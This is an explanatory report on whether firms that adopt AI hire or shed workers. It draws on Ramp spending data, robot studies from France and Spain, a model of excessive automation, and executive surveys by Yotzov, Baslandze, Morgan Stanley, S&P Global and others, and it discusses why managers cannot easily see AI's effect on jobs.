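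Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of this. They think it more likely that large companies adopt AI first because they have more data and can spread the cost over more sales. That explains the raw averages better than the adjusted figures, which compare each company with itself in other years and so can't reflect a permanent difference in size. Companies that grow quickly and adopt AI along the way can still produce the adjusted figures. The technology group, for example, includes Amazon and Tesla, which hired heavily for warehouses and factories during the decade.

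### Why an adopter might hire more people

Firms that invested in AI before chatbots existed also grew. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured investment by the share of a firm's workers whose résumés listed AI skills. Sales and employment grew faster at firms that invested more, mainly because they developed more new products. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption raised total employment at American firms but that its effects varied widely by occupation, according to a summary published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

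Unlike the scale effect, this explanation does not depend on AI making existing products cheaper, because new products can create jobs on their own. Suppose a firm needs four developers, at a total of $500,000 a year, to launch a second product that would earn $400,000 a year before their salaries. The launch would lose money, so the firm hires nobody. If two developers with AI tools can do the work for $250,000, the launch becomes profitable. The firm then hires both, and perhaps a salesperson, even though AI has halved the number of developers the product needs.

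Kharazian favours an explanation of this kind. He argues that AI lowers the fixed cost of building software, running an office or supporting customers, so firms can take on work they could not previously afford. Growth across departments fits this idea. Heavy spenders had 10% more sales staff than later adopters, 8% more administrators, 7% more engineers and 6% more customer service staff. If AI had mainly replaced workers, the departments most exposed to it should have grown less, but the data showed no strong link between a department's exposure and its growth. However, a start-up that had just raised money from investors would probably expand in much the same way.

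The delay before headcount rises can also be explained in two ways. Kharazian says firms spend the first six to 12 months learning what the tools are good for and reorganising work around them. But a firm can buy AI licences in an afternoon, while recruiting takes months, so a company that bought licences at the start of a planned expansion would show the same delay even if AI contributed nothing to its growth.

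The claim that light use achieves little has better support. Among European firms, an extra percentage point of spending on staff training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. Economists at the ECB also expect intensive use to raise productivity more, particularly when firms use AI to expand their products and services, but very few euro area firms use it intensively. Ramp's lighter spenders, who spent $3 per employee a month, may have used too little AI to affect headcount in either direction.

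Testing the mechanism directly would require data on sales, prices and new products, which the Ramp study doesn't have. Kharazian and colleagues accept that the mechanism "remains unresolved". Revenue per employee, the usual substitute, is a poor guide here. Under the assumptions of the elasticity formula, it would stay the same even if AI worked very well, because the price falls by as much as output per worker rises. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between revenue per employee and AI adoption, but this doesn't show that AI failed to raise output per worker. The Ramp data also can't rule out business stealing.

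The fixed-cost explanation implies that small firms should benefit most, but the studies disagree on this. Ramp's heavy spenders are small and growing. In Europe, Aldasoro and colleagues found the largest productivity gains at medium and large firms, and in Denmark the smaller adopters fell behind their earlier trend. The type of small firm may matter more than its size. A software start-up with investors' money usually wants to build more products than its staff can handle, so it can use any hours that AI saves. An accountancy practice with 30 employees and a stable list of clients may find it easier to leave the next vacancy unfilled.

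## Whether firms that do not adopt fall behind and lose the jobs

If adopters grow by taking customers from competitors, AI's job losses will appear at firms that don't use it. On this view, a firm that waits loses customers to a competitor that uses AI to offer lower prices or better products, and then has to cut staff. Industrial robots have had this effect in several countries, where firms that bought them added jobs and their competitors lost some. The evidence for AI is much thinner, and in Denmark employment at adopters fell behind employment at non-adopters.

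Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, made part of this argument in February 2026, when he cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap*, citing CNBC, reports that he said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and that he expected most other companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. He did not predict that companies that held back would lose customers, and the jobs he cut were at a company that had adopted AI.

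The argument that firms fall behind and lose jobs by not adopting AI requires that AI improves adopters' performance, that their extra business comes from competitors rather than new customers, and that late adopters cannot catch up. If they can catch up, a firm that waits can buy the same tools a year later and win its customers back.

### Adopters' profits

Most companies that use AI don't yet see it in their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of companies using AI that were extending it across the whole business rose from 38% to 44%. Just 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact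 significant, and that share did not grow either.

These figures are respondents' own estimates, and they can't show whether adopters do better than other firms, because almost nine in ten respondents worked for a company that used AI. Flat profits would not disprove the claim that firms without AI fall behind. If two insurers each save $10 million with AI and competition makes them pass all of it on to customers through lower premiums, neither earns more, but an insurer without AI has to match those premiums at its old costs. A company may therefore need AI to keep its customers even if AI adds nothing to its profits.

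Productivity and sales are better evidence of whether firms that do not adopt AI fall behind. European adopters produced 4% more per worker, and listed companies that adopted AI stopped falling behind on sales after 2022 but did not clearly pull ahead. An advantage of that size could matter in a business with thin margins, but it is unlikely to drive many competitors out quickly.

### What robots did to competitors

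*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots in that period, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Total hours worked grew 10.9% more at these firms than at the others, after adjustment for size, productivity, industry and area.

To find out whether robot buyers grew by taking business from competitors, the researchers measured how much each firm's products overlapped with those of robot buyers. Two firms might both make mainly furniture, for example, while one also sells metal parts in a market where robot buyers are strong. If robot buyers take business from competitors, the firm that sells metal parts should do worse. The results matched this prediction, with a competing firm's employment falling by 2.5% for each additional 10 percentage points of its markets that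 robot buyers held.

Across the industry, employment fell by 3.2% at the average level of robot adoption. Growth at the adopters added 0.7 percentage points, and losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9. The adopters added so little because they employed about a fifth of the workers and grew by an average of 3.5% when larger firms are given more weight. That weighting lowers the average because large adopters grew less than small ones.

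The overall effect on employment is much less certain than the losses at competitors. Given the margin of error around those losses, the overall effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to a fall of more than 6%. In the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues call the result a negative association between adoption and employment. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

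*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found a similar pattern in an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20–25% more, and they employed about 10% more people than similar firms without robots. In industries where robot users made half of all sales, other firms had 10% fewer jobs than they would have had without robots in the industry, and more of them closed. The two 10% figures can't be added together, because part of the adopters' lead may reflect job losses at the firms without robots.

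*Robots and firms*, a VoxEU summary by the same economists, reports that employment rose by more than 50% between 1998 and 2016 at firms that had adopted robots by 1998, and fell by more than 20% at firms that never adopted them. But that comparison covers only about 25 adopters and 63 other firms, and adopters were generally larger and more productive before they had any robots.

It is fairly well established that robots move jobs from competitors to adopters, but less clear that they reduce the total number of jobs in an industry, and more recent studies disagree on this. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found 4% more jobs at Dutch adopters and fewer at their competitors. *Robots and Work* found that employment rose by 15% at American factories that adopted robots and fell at those that did not, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry.

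### A two-firm example

A firm that adopts AI can hire people while its industry loses jobs. Suppose two bookkeeping firms each have 1,000 clients and 100 employees, or ten clients per employee. Firm A buys an AI tool that lets each employee serve 12.5 clients, and it lowers its fees. It wins 400 clients from Firm B and 50 small businesses that used to keep their own books.

| | Before AI | Only Firm A adopts | Both firms adopt |
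|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A: clients | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,025 |
| Firm A: employees | 100 | 116 | 82 |
| Firm B: clients | 1,000 | 600 | 1,025 |
| Firm B: employees | 100 | 60 | 82 |
| Industry: employees | 200 | 176 | 164 |

When only Firm A adopts AI, it gains 16 jobs and Firm B loses 40, a net loss of 24. The 400 clients who switched to Firm A need 32 employees there, down from 40 at Firm B. Firm A's original clients now need 80 employees instead of 100, and the 50 new clients need four.

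If Firm B then buys the same tool and the firms split the market equally, Firm B recovers from 60 employees to 82, but total employment falls further, from 176 to 164. "Adopt or fall behind" is good advice for Firm B in this example, even though the industry loses 12 more jobs when Firm B follows it. To employ 200 people again, the two firms would need 2,500 clients between them, 25% more than they had at the start.

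### Why AI may differ from robots

Few firms could afford robots. A robot can cost $50,000 to $100,000 with installation and programming, and hardly any of the smallest fifth of French manufacturers bought one. Large adopters could therefore stay ahead of most competitors for years. But most AI adopters in Ramp's payment data spent only about $3 per employee a month on it, and a quarter of US firms already use AI, so competitors can copy an adopter much sooner.

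Manufacturers also sell goods that customers can usually buy elsewhere, often from abroad. In Spain, robots raised productivity only at firms that exported. Many firms that use AI, such as dental practices and small accountancy firms, serve local clients who seldom change supplier, so a competitor with lower costs will take longer to win those clients. Software companies are more like manufacturers because they can sell to customers anywhere.

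Companies that use AI can also take business from their suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The software vendor loses that sale even if it uses AI heavily itself.

The Danish results fit the argument less well. If adopters had been taking customers from firms without AI, their employment should have held up better than at those firms. Instead, it dropped 11% further below trend. Danish adopters might have gained customers and served them with fewer people, but checking this would require data on their sales. Ramp's heavy spenders fit the argument better because they grew, but the study could not show whether their competitors shrank. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* also notes that its estimates can't rule out business stealing.

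### Whether latecomers can catch up

Waiting to adopt AI has some advantages. Michael Chui, who co-wrote McKinsey's report, notes that the cost per token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for, has fallen, although companies' use has grown even faster. A firm that starts later pays less per unit of work for a better model. It can also copy the uses that worked at other firms and skip those that failed.

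Early adopters have had more time to learn and to reorganise their work, and a latecomer can't buy that experience with a licence. Nearly three-quarters of the companies in McKinsey's top 6% had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But if Kharazian is right that firms need six to 12 months to learn what the tools are good for, a firm that starts a year late may be only about a year behind. Data could give early adopters a more lasting advantage, for example if they improve their systems with records of their customers' questions that a latecomer doesn't have.

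The share of companies in the top group has stayed at 6%, although one would expect it to rise each year if early experience gave companies an ever-growing lead. The group contains only 92 respondents, however. The clearest gap in McKinsey's figures is between large and small companies. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share that had moved beyond trials of AI agents, which carry out several steps of work on their own, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22%. Small companies' size may hold them back, in which case starting earlier would not have helped them much.

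The Spanish robot data can't settle the question, because the long-run comparison leaves out late adopters, such as a firm that bought its first robot in 2005 and then caught up. Danish firms may provide a better test in a few years, because roughly half of those that had no AI in 2023 have since started using it.

### A race that lowers profits for everyone

Competition could also push firms to replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, people who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales at every firm. The firm that replaced them keeps all the wage savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

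Suppose seven identical firms pay each worker $50,000 a year, and AI can do the same work for $15,000. Replacing a worker saves $35,000. With the paper's illustrative values, the worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the seven firms' products. Each replacement therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by $17,500, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only a seventh of that, or $2,500.

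The model also assumes that each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. At the integration cost the paper uses as an example, each of the seven firms replaces 65% of its workers, although they would all earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

| What the firms do | Change in annual profit per original worker |
|---|---|
| All seven replace 35% of workers | about +$3,060 |
| All seven replace 65% of workers | about +$810 |
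| One firm replaces nobody, the other six replace 65% | −$9,750 at the firm that replaces nobody |

The firms can't solve this simply by agreeing to stop at 35%, because each of them would earn more by breaking the agreement. In general, the share of workers that each firm replaces exceeds the share that would be best for all of them by:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

Here ℓ is the total sales lost per replaced worker, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how quickly integration gets harder. The excess is zero with one firm, because a monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, and it grows with the number of competitors.

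The model supports only part of the argument that firms that don't adopt AI fall behind and lose jobs. A firm that replaces no workers does badly but keeps its whole workforce, and the job losses occur at the firms that adopt AI. This is because the basic version of the model fixes each firm's output, so firms can't take customers from each other. In an extension where AI also raises output, firms try to win market share and automate even more.

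The model's result depends heavily on how much the replaced workers spent on the firms' products. Half of their income is far too high for a single industry, since bookkeepers, for example, spend very little on bookkeeping. That share is more reasonable for the economy as a whole, but company owners also spend money there, and the basic model assumes they buy none of the firms' products. According to the paper, firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their profits. If replaced workers found better-paid jobs, however, firms would automate too little. The paper describes this as unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The model is a reason to take the possibility of excessive automation seriously, but it contains no measurements of how much firms are automating now.

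### Employment across the economy

Data covering many employers can help show whether jobs lost at one firm reappear at another. If a lot of work had moved from other firms to adopters, hours worked at the two groups should have diverged. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no such divergence up to the end of 2024, which is evidence against a large shift in those early years, at least in the occupations it covered.

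Results for young US workers are more worrying. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, and found a 13% relative decline in employment among those aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cut in hiring by companies that adopted AI. But a comparison of occupations can't show whether the jobs disappeared at adopters or at their competitors.

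A fall in hiring at firms that do not adopt AI may also reflect a slump that has nothing to do with AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* estimates that contractions across whole occupations account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. At firms that had not adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, by mid-2025, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. The slump in technical jobs affected adopters as well, so these figures alone do not show that non-adopters were losing out to competitors with AI.

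*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) reports that newer research linking graduates' degree subjects to their employment and earnings strengthens the case that AI plays a role, but that the correction after the technology hiring boom remains a rival explanation. Many of the affected graduates have ended up in retail and food service, according to *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026). *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) mentions anecdotal reports that others are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If those firms are also slower to adopt AI, they may be gaining staff because of adopters' decisions, the opposite of what the falling-behind argument predicts.

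Employers describe entry-level hiring more positively. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they reduced it. These are shares of employers, not jobs, so cuts at a few large companies could outweigh gains at many small ones that each hired one more person.

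The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

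The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the projected trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be about 700,000 jobs smaller. The fall of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 doesn't depend on a projection, so it is firmer evidence that white-collar employment has weakened. Both figures combine firms that use AI with firms that don't.

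In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy, which points towards AI as a cause. But demand may be recovering in some fields exposed to AI. Finance and professional services led a rise in job openings in October 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), although the hiring rate held steady.

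Studies that follow existing firms also miss jobs at firms that didn't exist when the study began. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns more generally that standard data can miss some of the jobs that new technologies create. Suppose a new bookkeeping firm starts with AI and takes 250 of Firm B's original clients. Firm B then needs 25 fewer employees, and the new firm hires 20. A study that follows only Firms A and B would count 25 lost jobs, although the net loss is five.

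The French robot study covers only manufacturers that were active throughout 2010 to 2015, so it also leaves out jobs at new firms. It excludes jobs lost when firms closed as well, and this omission works in the opposite direction. If French firms without robots were more likely to close, as Spanish ones were, the study understates the losses among competitors.

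## Why executives say it is too early to know

In February 2026 Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, compared fears about AI with predictions in 1969 that computers would make managers unnecessary, because managers mostly passed on information. Bank of America now has 20,000 managers, and the number of people working in the US doubled from 80 million to 160 million between 1969 and 2019. He added that "we'll find out in the future" whether AI will follow the same pattern (Pringle, 2026, *Brian Moynihan isn’t so worried about an AI jobs bloodbath*).

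This comparison is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is weak evidence about employment at firms that adopt a technology. The US workforce grew partly because the population grew and more women took paid jobs, so it could have doubled even if every company that bought a computer had shrunk.

Executives who are surer whether jobs will rise or fall don't offer a net figure either. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, has said that AI "will eliminate jobs" and called for plans to retrain people or let them retire early. Stephen Byrd, a research head at the bank Morgan Stanley, was surprised by the job losses in the bank's survey, but he still thinks it is too early to say definitively that AI is one of the main forces behind recent changes in the labour market (Morgan Stanley, *AI's Impact Accelerates*, 2026).

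Yotzov and colleagues say forecasting is difficult because AI is changing quickly, which makes past trends a poor guide, and because it may have no close historical parallel. They add that nobody, including the people who build AI, knows enough about every industry to predict how each will use it. But executives know their own firms well, so the researchers asked thousands of them about those firms and combined the answers.

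### Nearly 6,000 executives on their own firms

The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Executives estimated AI's effect on the number of employees at their firm over the past three years and over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%.

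| | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on jobs in the past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
| Average effect on jobs in the past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect on productivity in the next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Expected effect on jobs in the next three years | −1.2% | −1.4% | smaller than in the US or UK | smaller than in the US or UK |

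The few job gains and losses so far almost cancel out. Executives expect more change in future, although 63% still foresee no effect on jobs. 26% expect a fall and 11% a rise, and the average forecast is a fall of 0.7%.

That average depends on how the researchers converted the answers into numbers. They counted a firm that plans to halve its staff as cutting only 7.5%. About 8% of firms expected a large cut, so if those cuts averaged 15% instead, the overall fall would be about 1.3%.

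The average also weights each country by its number of responses, and Yotzov and colleagues received the most from Germany. They equate the 0.7% fall with about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. But if the US forecast of a 1.2% fall applied to all of the roughly 160 million US workers, the US alone would lose about 1.9 million jobs.

The forecasts for productivity, output and jobs roughly add up. Output equals the number of employees multiplied by output per employee, so for small changes the percentages can simply be added:

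change in output ≈ change in productivity + change in jobs = 1.4% − 0.7% = 0.7%

The published figure for output is 0.8%, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. The researchers derived the output figure from the other two, so this agreement doesn't make the forecasts more credible. The figure does show that executives expect to sell more, but not enough to keep the same number of people busy. If a 1.4% productivity gain raises sales by 0.8%, the elasticity is about 0.6, well below the 1 needed to keep jobs steady.

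In some industries the answers are harder to reconcile. Executives at UK hotels and restaurants expected AI to cut their jobs by 1.8%, one of the largest falls, but expected much smaller productivity gains than those at information or administrative firms did. Their sales would have to shrink unless productivity rose by about as much as jobs fell. AI seems unlikely to make restaurants sell fewer meals, so some of these executives may have been thinking of other pressures on staffing.

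Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees. On average, the employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 1.2 points with the four-country average for executives, but that compares US employees with mostly European executives.

Executives know more than employees about hiring plans, but many have little experience with AI tools. They use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, compared with about 1.8 hours for employees. Among executives, 28% don't use it at work at all, and another 41% use it for an hour or less a week.

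In earlier rounds of the US and UK surveys, executives predicted their firms' total sales and headcount a year ahead quite accurately. The researchers take this as a reason to trust the AI forecasts too. But executives can compare a forecast of total headcount with the actual figure a year later and learn from any mistake. Company accounts don't show how much of a change in headcount AI caused, so executives get no such feedback on their AI forecasts.

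### Finance chiefs in the United States

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025 and also found little expected change in total employment. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the answers that AI would reduce US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs (95% confidence interval roughly 260,000 to 740,000). Half of the companies wrote that AI would not replace any roles, 44% described some replacement, and 6% were unsure.

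The total change is small, but large and small companies expected opposite changes. Those with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. Large companies planned bigger cuts in routine clerical work, such as data entry, while small ones planned bigger increases in technical staff, such as engineers and data analysts. The finance chiefs expected the clerical share of the workforce to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028. A clerk who loses a job at a large insurer is unlikely to get an engineering job at a small software firm, so many people could end up worse off even if total employment hardly changes.

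The executives also described in their own words which roles AI would replace or improve. They mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement for office and administrative jobs, but only about 0.6 times as often for computer and IT jobs.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity gains from AI in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and they calculated the gain from the executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment. The calculated gain was 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026. The direct answers were higher, and the gain executives believed they had achieved in 2025 was about as large as the calculated gain for 2026.

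The authors think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements in productivity. If an accounts department closes the monthly books in three days instead of five, it has become more productive, but the company earns nothing extra until someone uses the time saved. The same gap would appear if managers overrated the tools they had bought, in which case they might also be overestimating how many people they could do without.

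### Surveys that found job losses

The 935 executives in Morgan Stanley's survey reported much larger effects. They said that over 12 months AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled, while new hires added 18%. The bank puts the net loss at 4%, although the rounded figures give 5%. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reports that a second round, covering banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services, found a net loss of 5%.

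Morgan Stanley's results differ from those of other surveys partly because of the companies it chose. It included only companies that had used AI for at least a year, and for the first round it chose five industries in which it expected large effects soon, including transport, car making and food retail. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms across the economy, about three in ten of which didn't use AI. But excluding non-users would hardly change their results. If the whole US effect of −0.09% came from the 78% of firms that used AI, the average effect at those firms would be about −0.12%.

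Results also vary too much between countries for a single global figure to be very informative. Morgan Stanley found a net gain of 2% in the United States, while ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount* reports a net loss of 8% in the UK.

The shares of jobs eliminated and added also look too large to be the effect of AI alone. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons, which adds up to around 12% of the country's jobs over a year. If AI alone had eliminated 11% of jobs at typical companies, it would account for nearly all layoffs. The comparison is rough, because the companies Morgan Stanley surveyed were not typical and most were in countries whose labour markets differ from that of the US. But some respondents probably included ordinary turnover in their answers, which would inflate both the losses and the hires.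 Byrd says the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario".

A survey by S&P Global, a financial data company, also found more losses than gains, but it counted businesses rather than jobs. It asked companies in its Purchasing Managers' Index, a regular business survey, whether AI had changed their number of employees. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that the share of businesses that had cut staff because of AI over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points larger than the share that had added staff because of it. Among large companies, the difference was 8 points.

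This kind of figure, called a net balance, doesn't measure how many jobs firms added or cut. Suppose ten out of 100 firms each cut one job because of AI, five each add three jobs, and the rest stay the same. The net balance is −5 points, even though the firms gained five jobs overall.

S&P Global's result is compatible with the near-zero effects Yotzov and colleagues found. If affected firms typically changed their headcount by 2.5%, a balance of −5 points would mean an average effect of about −0.13%, which is very close to the averages executives reported in the United States and the UK.

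| Survey | Who answered | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives across the economy in four countries | AI's effect on headcount over three years | Close to zero |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US finance chiefs | Expected effect on headcount in 2026 | Fall of less than 0.4% |
| Morgan Stanley | Executives at firms that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries | Jobs eliminated, left unfilled and added over 12 months | Net loss of 4% |
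| De Lima and colleagues | Businesses in many countries | Whether AI had raised or lowered headcount over 12 months | 5 points more firms reduced staff than added them |

In all four surveys, large companies reported or expected worse effects on jobs than small ones. Morgan Stanley found a net gain of 4% at the smallest companies in its survey and the largest net loss at those with 501 to 1,000 employees. Danish wage records, however, showed a shortfall at small adopters and none at large ones. Executives at large companies may be more likely to have a formal plan for AI and to attribute staffing changes to it, while the owner of a small firm may just not get round to hiring. The discrepancy could also arise because the surveys cover countries other than Denmark.

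### Forecasts and outcomes

In October 2026 the consultancy Deloitte reported that 52% of finance chiefs at large UK companies expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year. Deloitte surveyed only 66 people, according to the Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), so the 52% represents 34 of them, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Two-thirds of the respondents said they had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI.

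Far fewer firms have cut jobs so far. In a June 2026 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), 6% of businesses that used AI to improve their operations said it had reduced their headcount, 1% said it had increased it, and 63% reported no change. The remaining 30% or so were presumably unsure or thought the question didn't apply to them. In September 2025, 4% of all businesses using AI reported a fall in headcount, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025). The two figures don't establish a rise, because the 2026 figure covers only firms that use AI to improve operations, and these are more likely to cut jobs than other AI users.

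The US Census Bureau survey described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that AI had led to job cuts at 2% of firms. If that means 2% of all firms, not just those using AI, then about one in nine firms using AI would have cut jobs because of it.

The finance chiefs could still be right despite these figures, because they were forecasting the year to autumn 2027, while the official surveys asked about the past. Deloitte's respondents also work mainly at large companies, 37 of them in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250 share indexes, whereas the ONS sample is mostly small businesses. A company that leaves one post empty because of AI counts in the 52% the same as one that closes a department, so the forecast could come true with little effect on total employment.

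Finance chiefs at big companies forecast far more job cuts for the year ahead than AI users report, but expectations at more ordinary firms are much closer to experience. In December 2025, 5% of UK businesses that planned to adopt AI within three months expected it to reduce their headcount, and 4% of those already using it said it had done so, according to official figures republished by Caithness Business.

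S&P Global asked businesses about both expected and past job changes, which allows a more direct comparison. Its *Generative AI and the workforce* reported that businesses expecting AI to add jobs in the 12 months to October 2025 outnumbered those expecting losses by 5 percentage points, a balance of +5. When S&P Global later asked about the previous 12 months, the balance was −5. Large companies had forecast −4 and reported −8. Businesses had therefore underestimated the losses, though the two surveys may not have covered exactly the same months or firms. For the next year, large companies expect a balance of −13, and the figure for all businesses is −2.

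Executives' expectations are also changing quickly. In early 2025, UK executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the turn of 2026, they expected a 1.4% reduction, ten times the effect they reported for the previous three years. The share of UK finance chiefs who told Deloitte they had become more optimistic about AI over the past year rose from 39% in the third quarter of 2024 to 73% in July 2026, according to Scottish Business News' *CFO optimism in AI surges as uncertainty eases*. Executives may have learned what the tools can do in their own firms, or they may be responding to the same news as everyone else.

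### Why managers can't see the effect from inside

A manager knows how many people the firm employs but not how many it would employ without AI. A Danish firm that adopted AI and has five fewer employees than its earlier trend implied may still have grown and dismissed nobody, so its manager could honestly report that AI has had no effect. The manager may be right, because weak demand could explain the shortfall. Nine in ten executives can therefore report no effect even though Danish wage records show a shortfall, but their answers can't establish whether AI caused it.

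The changes that executives expect are also small compared with ordinary turnover. A fall of 0.7% over three years is seven jobs at a company with 1,000 employees, and about a seventh of a job at a company with 20. If 15% of staff at the larger company leave each year, about 450 people will go in that time. To identify AI's effect, a manager would have to know which seven vacancies stayed empty because of it. UK firms that expected AI to reduce employment expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

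Many firms have not used AI enough to notice much effect. Among UK businesses that use AI and have at least ten employees, only 10% use it extensively, and only 15% have more than half of their employees using it in their daily work, according to ONS. The typical small company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. De Lima and colleagues report that only 37% of AI projects from the past year were in use and delivering value.

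Managers report job cuts more often at firms that have built AI into their operations. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* describes a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 54% of firms used AI, and 95% of the small and medium-sized firms using it said it had not changed the size of their workforce. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais used data from the same organisation and found that about one firm in ten had AI tailored to its business. Around a fifth of these firms said AI had led them to reduce staff. Together, these figures suggest that a bit under a fifth of firms with AI have tailored systems, and a fifth of that is nearly 4% of all users, which could account for most of the 5% that reported any change.

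In US Census data, too, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. Wider use by individual workers had no clear link with cuts once researchers accounted for those two factors. A few employees drafting emails with a chatbot may save time without changing how many people the firm needs, whereas a system that processes invoices from start to finish can eliminate a job. But a firm that already wants to cut staff has more reason to pay for such a system, so these figures can't show that deeper use causes job losses.

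Executives at large employers, whose decisions affect the most jobs, may also know the least about how their staff use AI. ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI and how many of their employees used it.

Other economic changes make AI's effect on jobs harder to isolate. UK firms are adopting AI while high employment costs encourage them to expand with fewer staff, according to The Straits Times. De Lima and colleagues found that 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That is 83% of the index, far more than the share of businesses that blamed AI, so they conclude that other factors were probably at least as important in many cases.

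Some job losses have no single cause. Suppose an employee leaves just after wages have gone up. The manager leaves the post empty to save the salary, which is possible only because the remaining staff use AI to handle the extra work. With lower wages or without AI, the firm would have hired a replacement. Managers in this position could correctly name either AI or costs as the cause in a survey.

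### Whether it is convenient to say that nobody knows

Executives who expect to need fewer people have good reasons not to say so. Employees might leave before the company is ready, unions might demand guarantees, and politicians might take an interest. De Lima and colleagues expect organised labour to press for stronger protections. Executives also have reasons to exaggerate AI's effect, since investors like to hear about savings and a layoff attributed to AI can sound like progress.

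Research surveys are a partial check on both motives, because executives gain little by trying to impress or reassure anyone when researchers publish only combined or anonymised answers. Executives across the economy report almost no effect on jobs so far in those surveys too, so they are unlikely to be using public caution to hide large cuts that they know AI has already caused.

Many executives are less uncertain about the future. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 37% expected AI to change their headcount within three years, and about seven in ten of those expected a fall. The surveys can also make executives look more certain than they are. Baslandze and colleagues leave "not sure" answers out of their averages.

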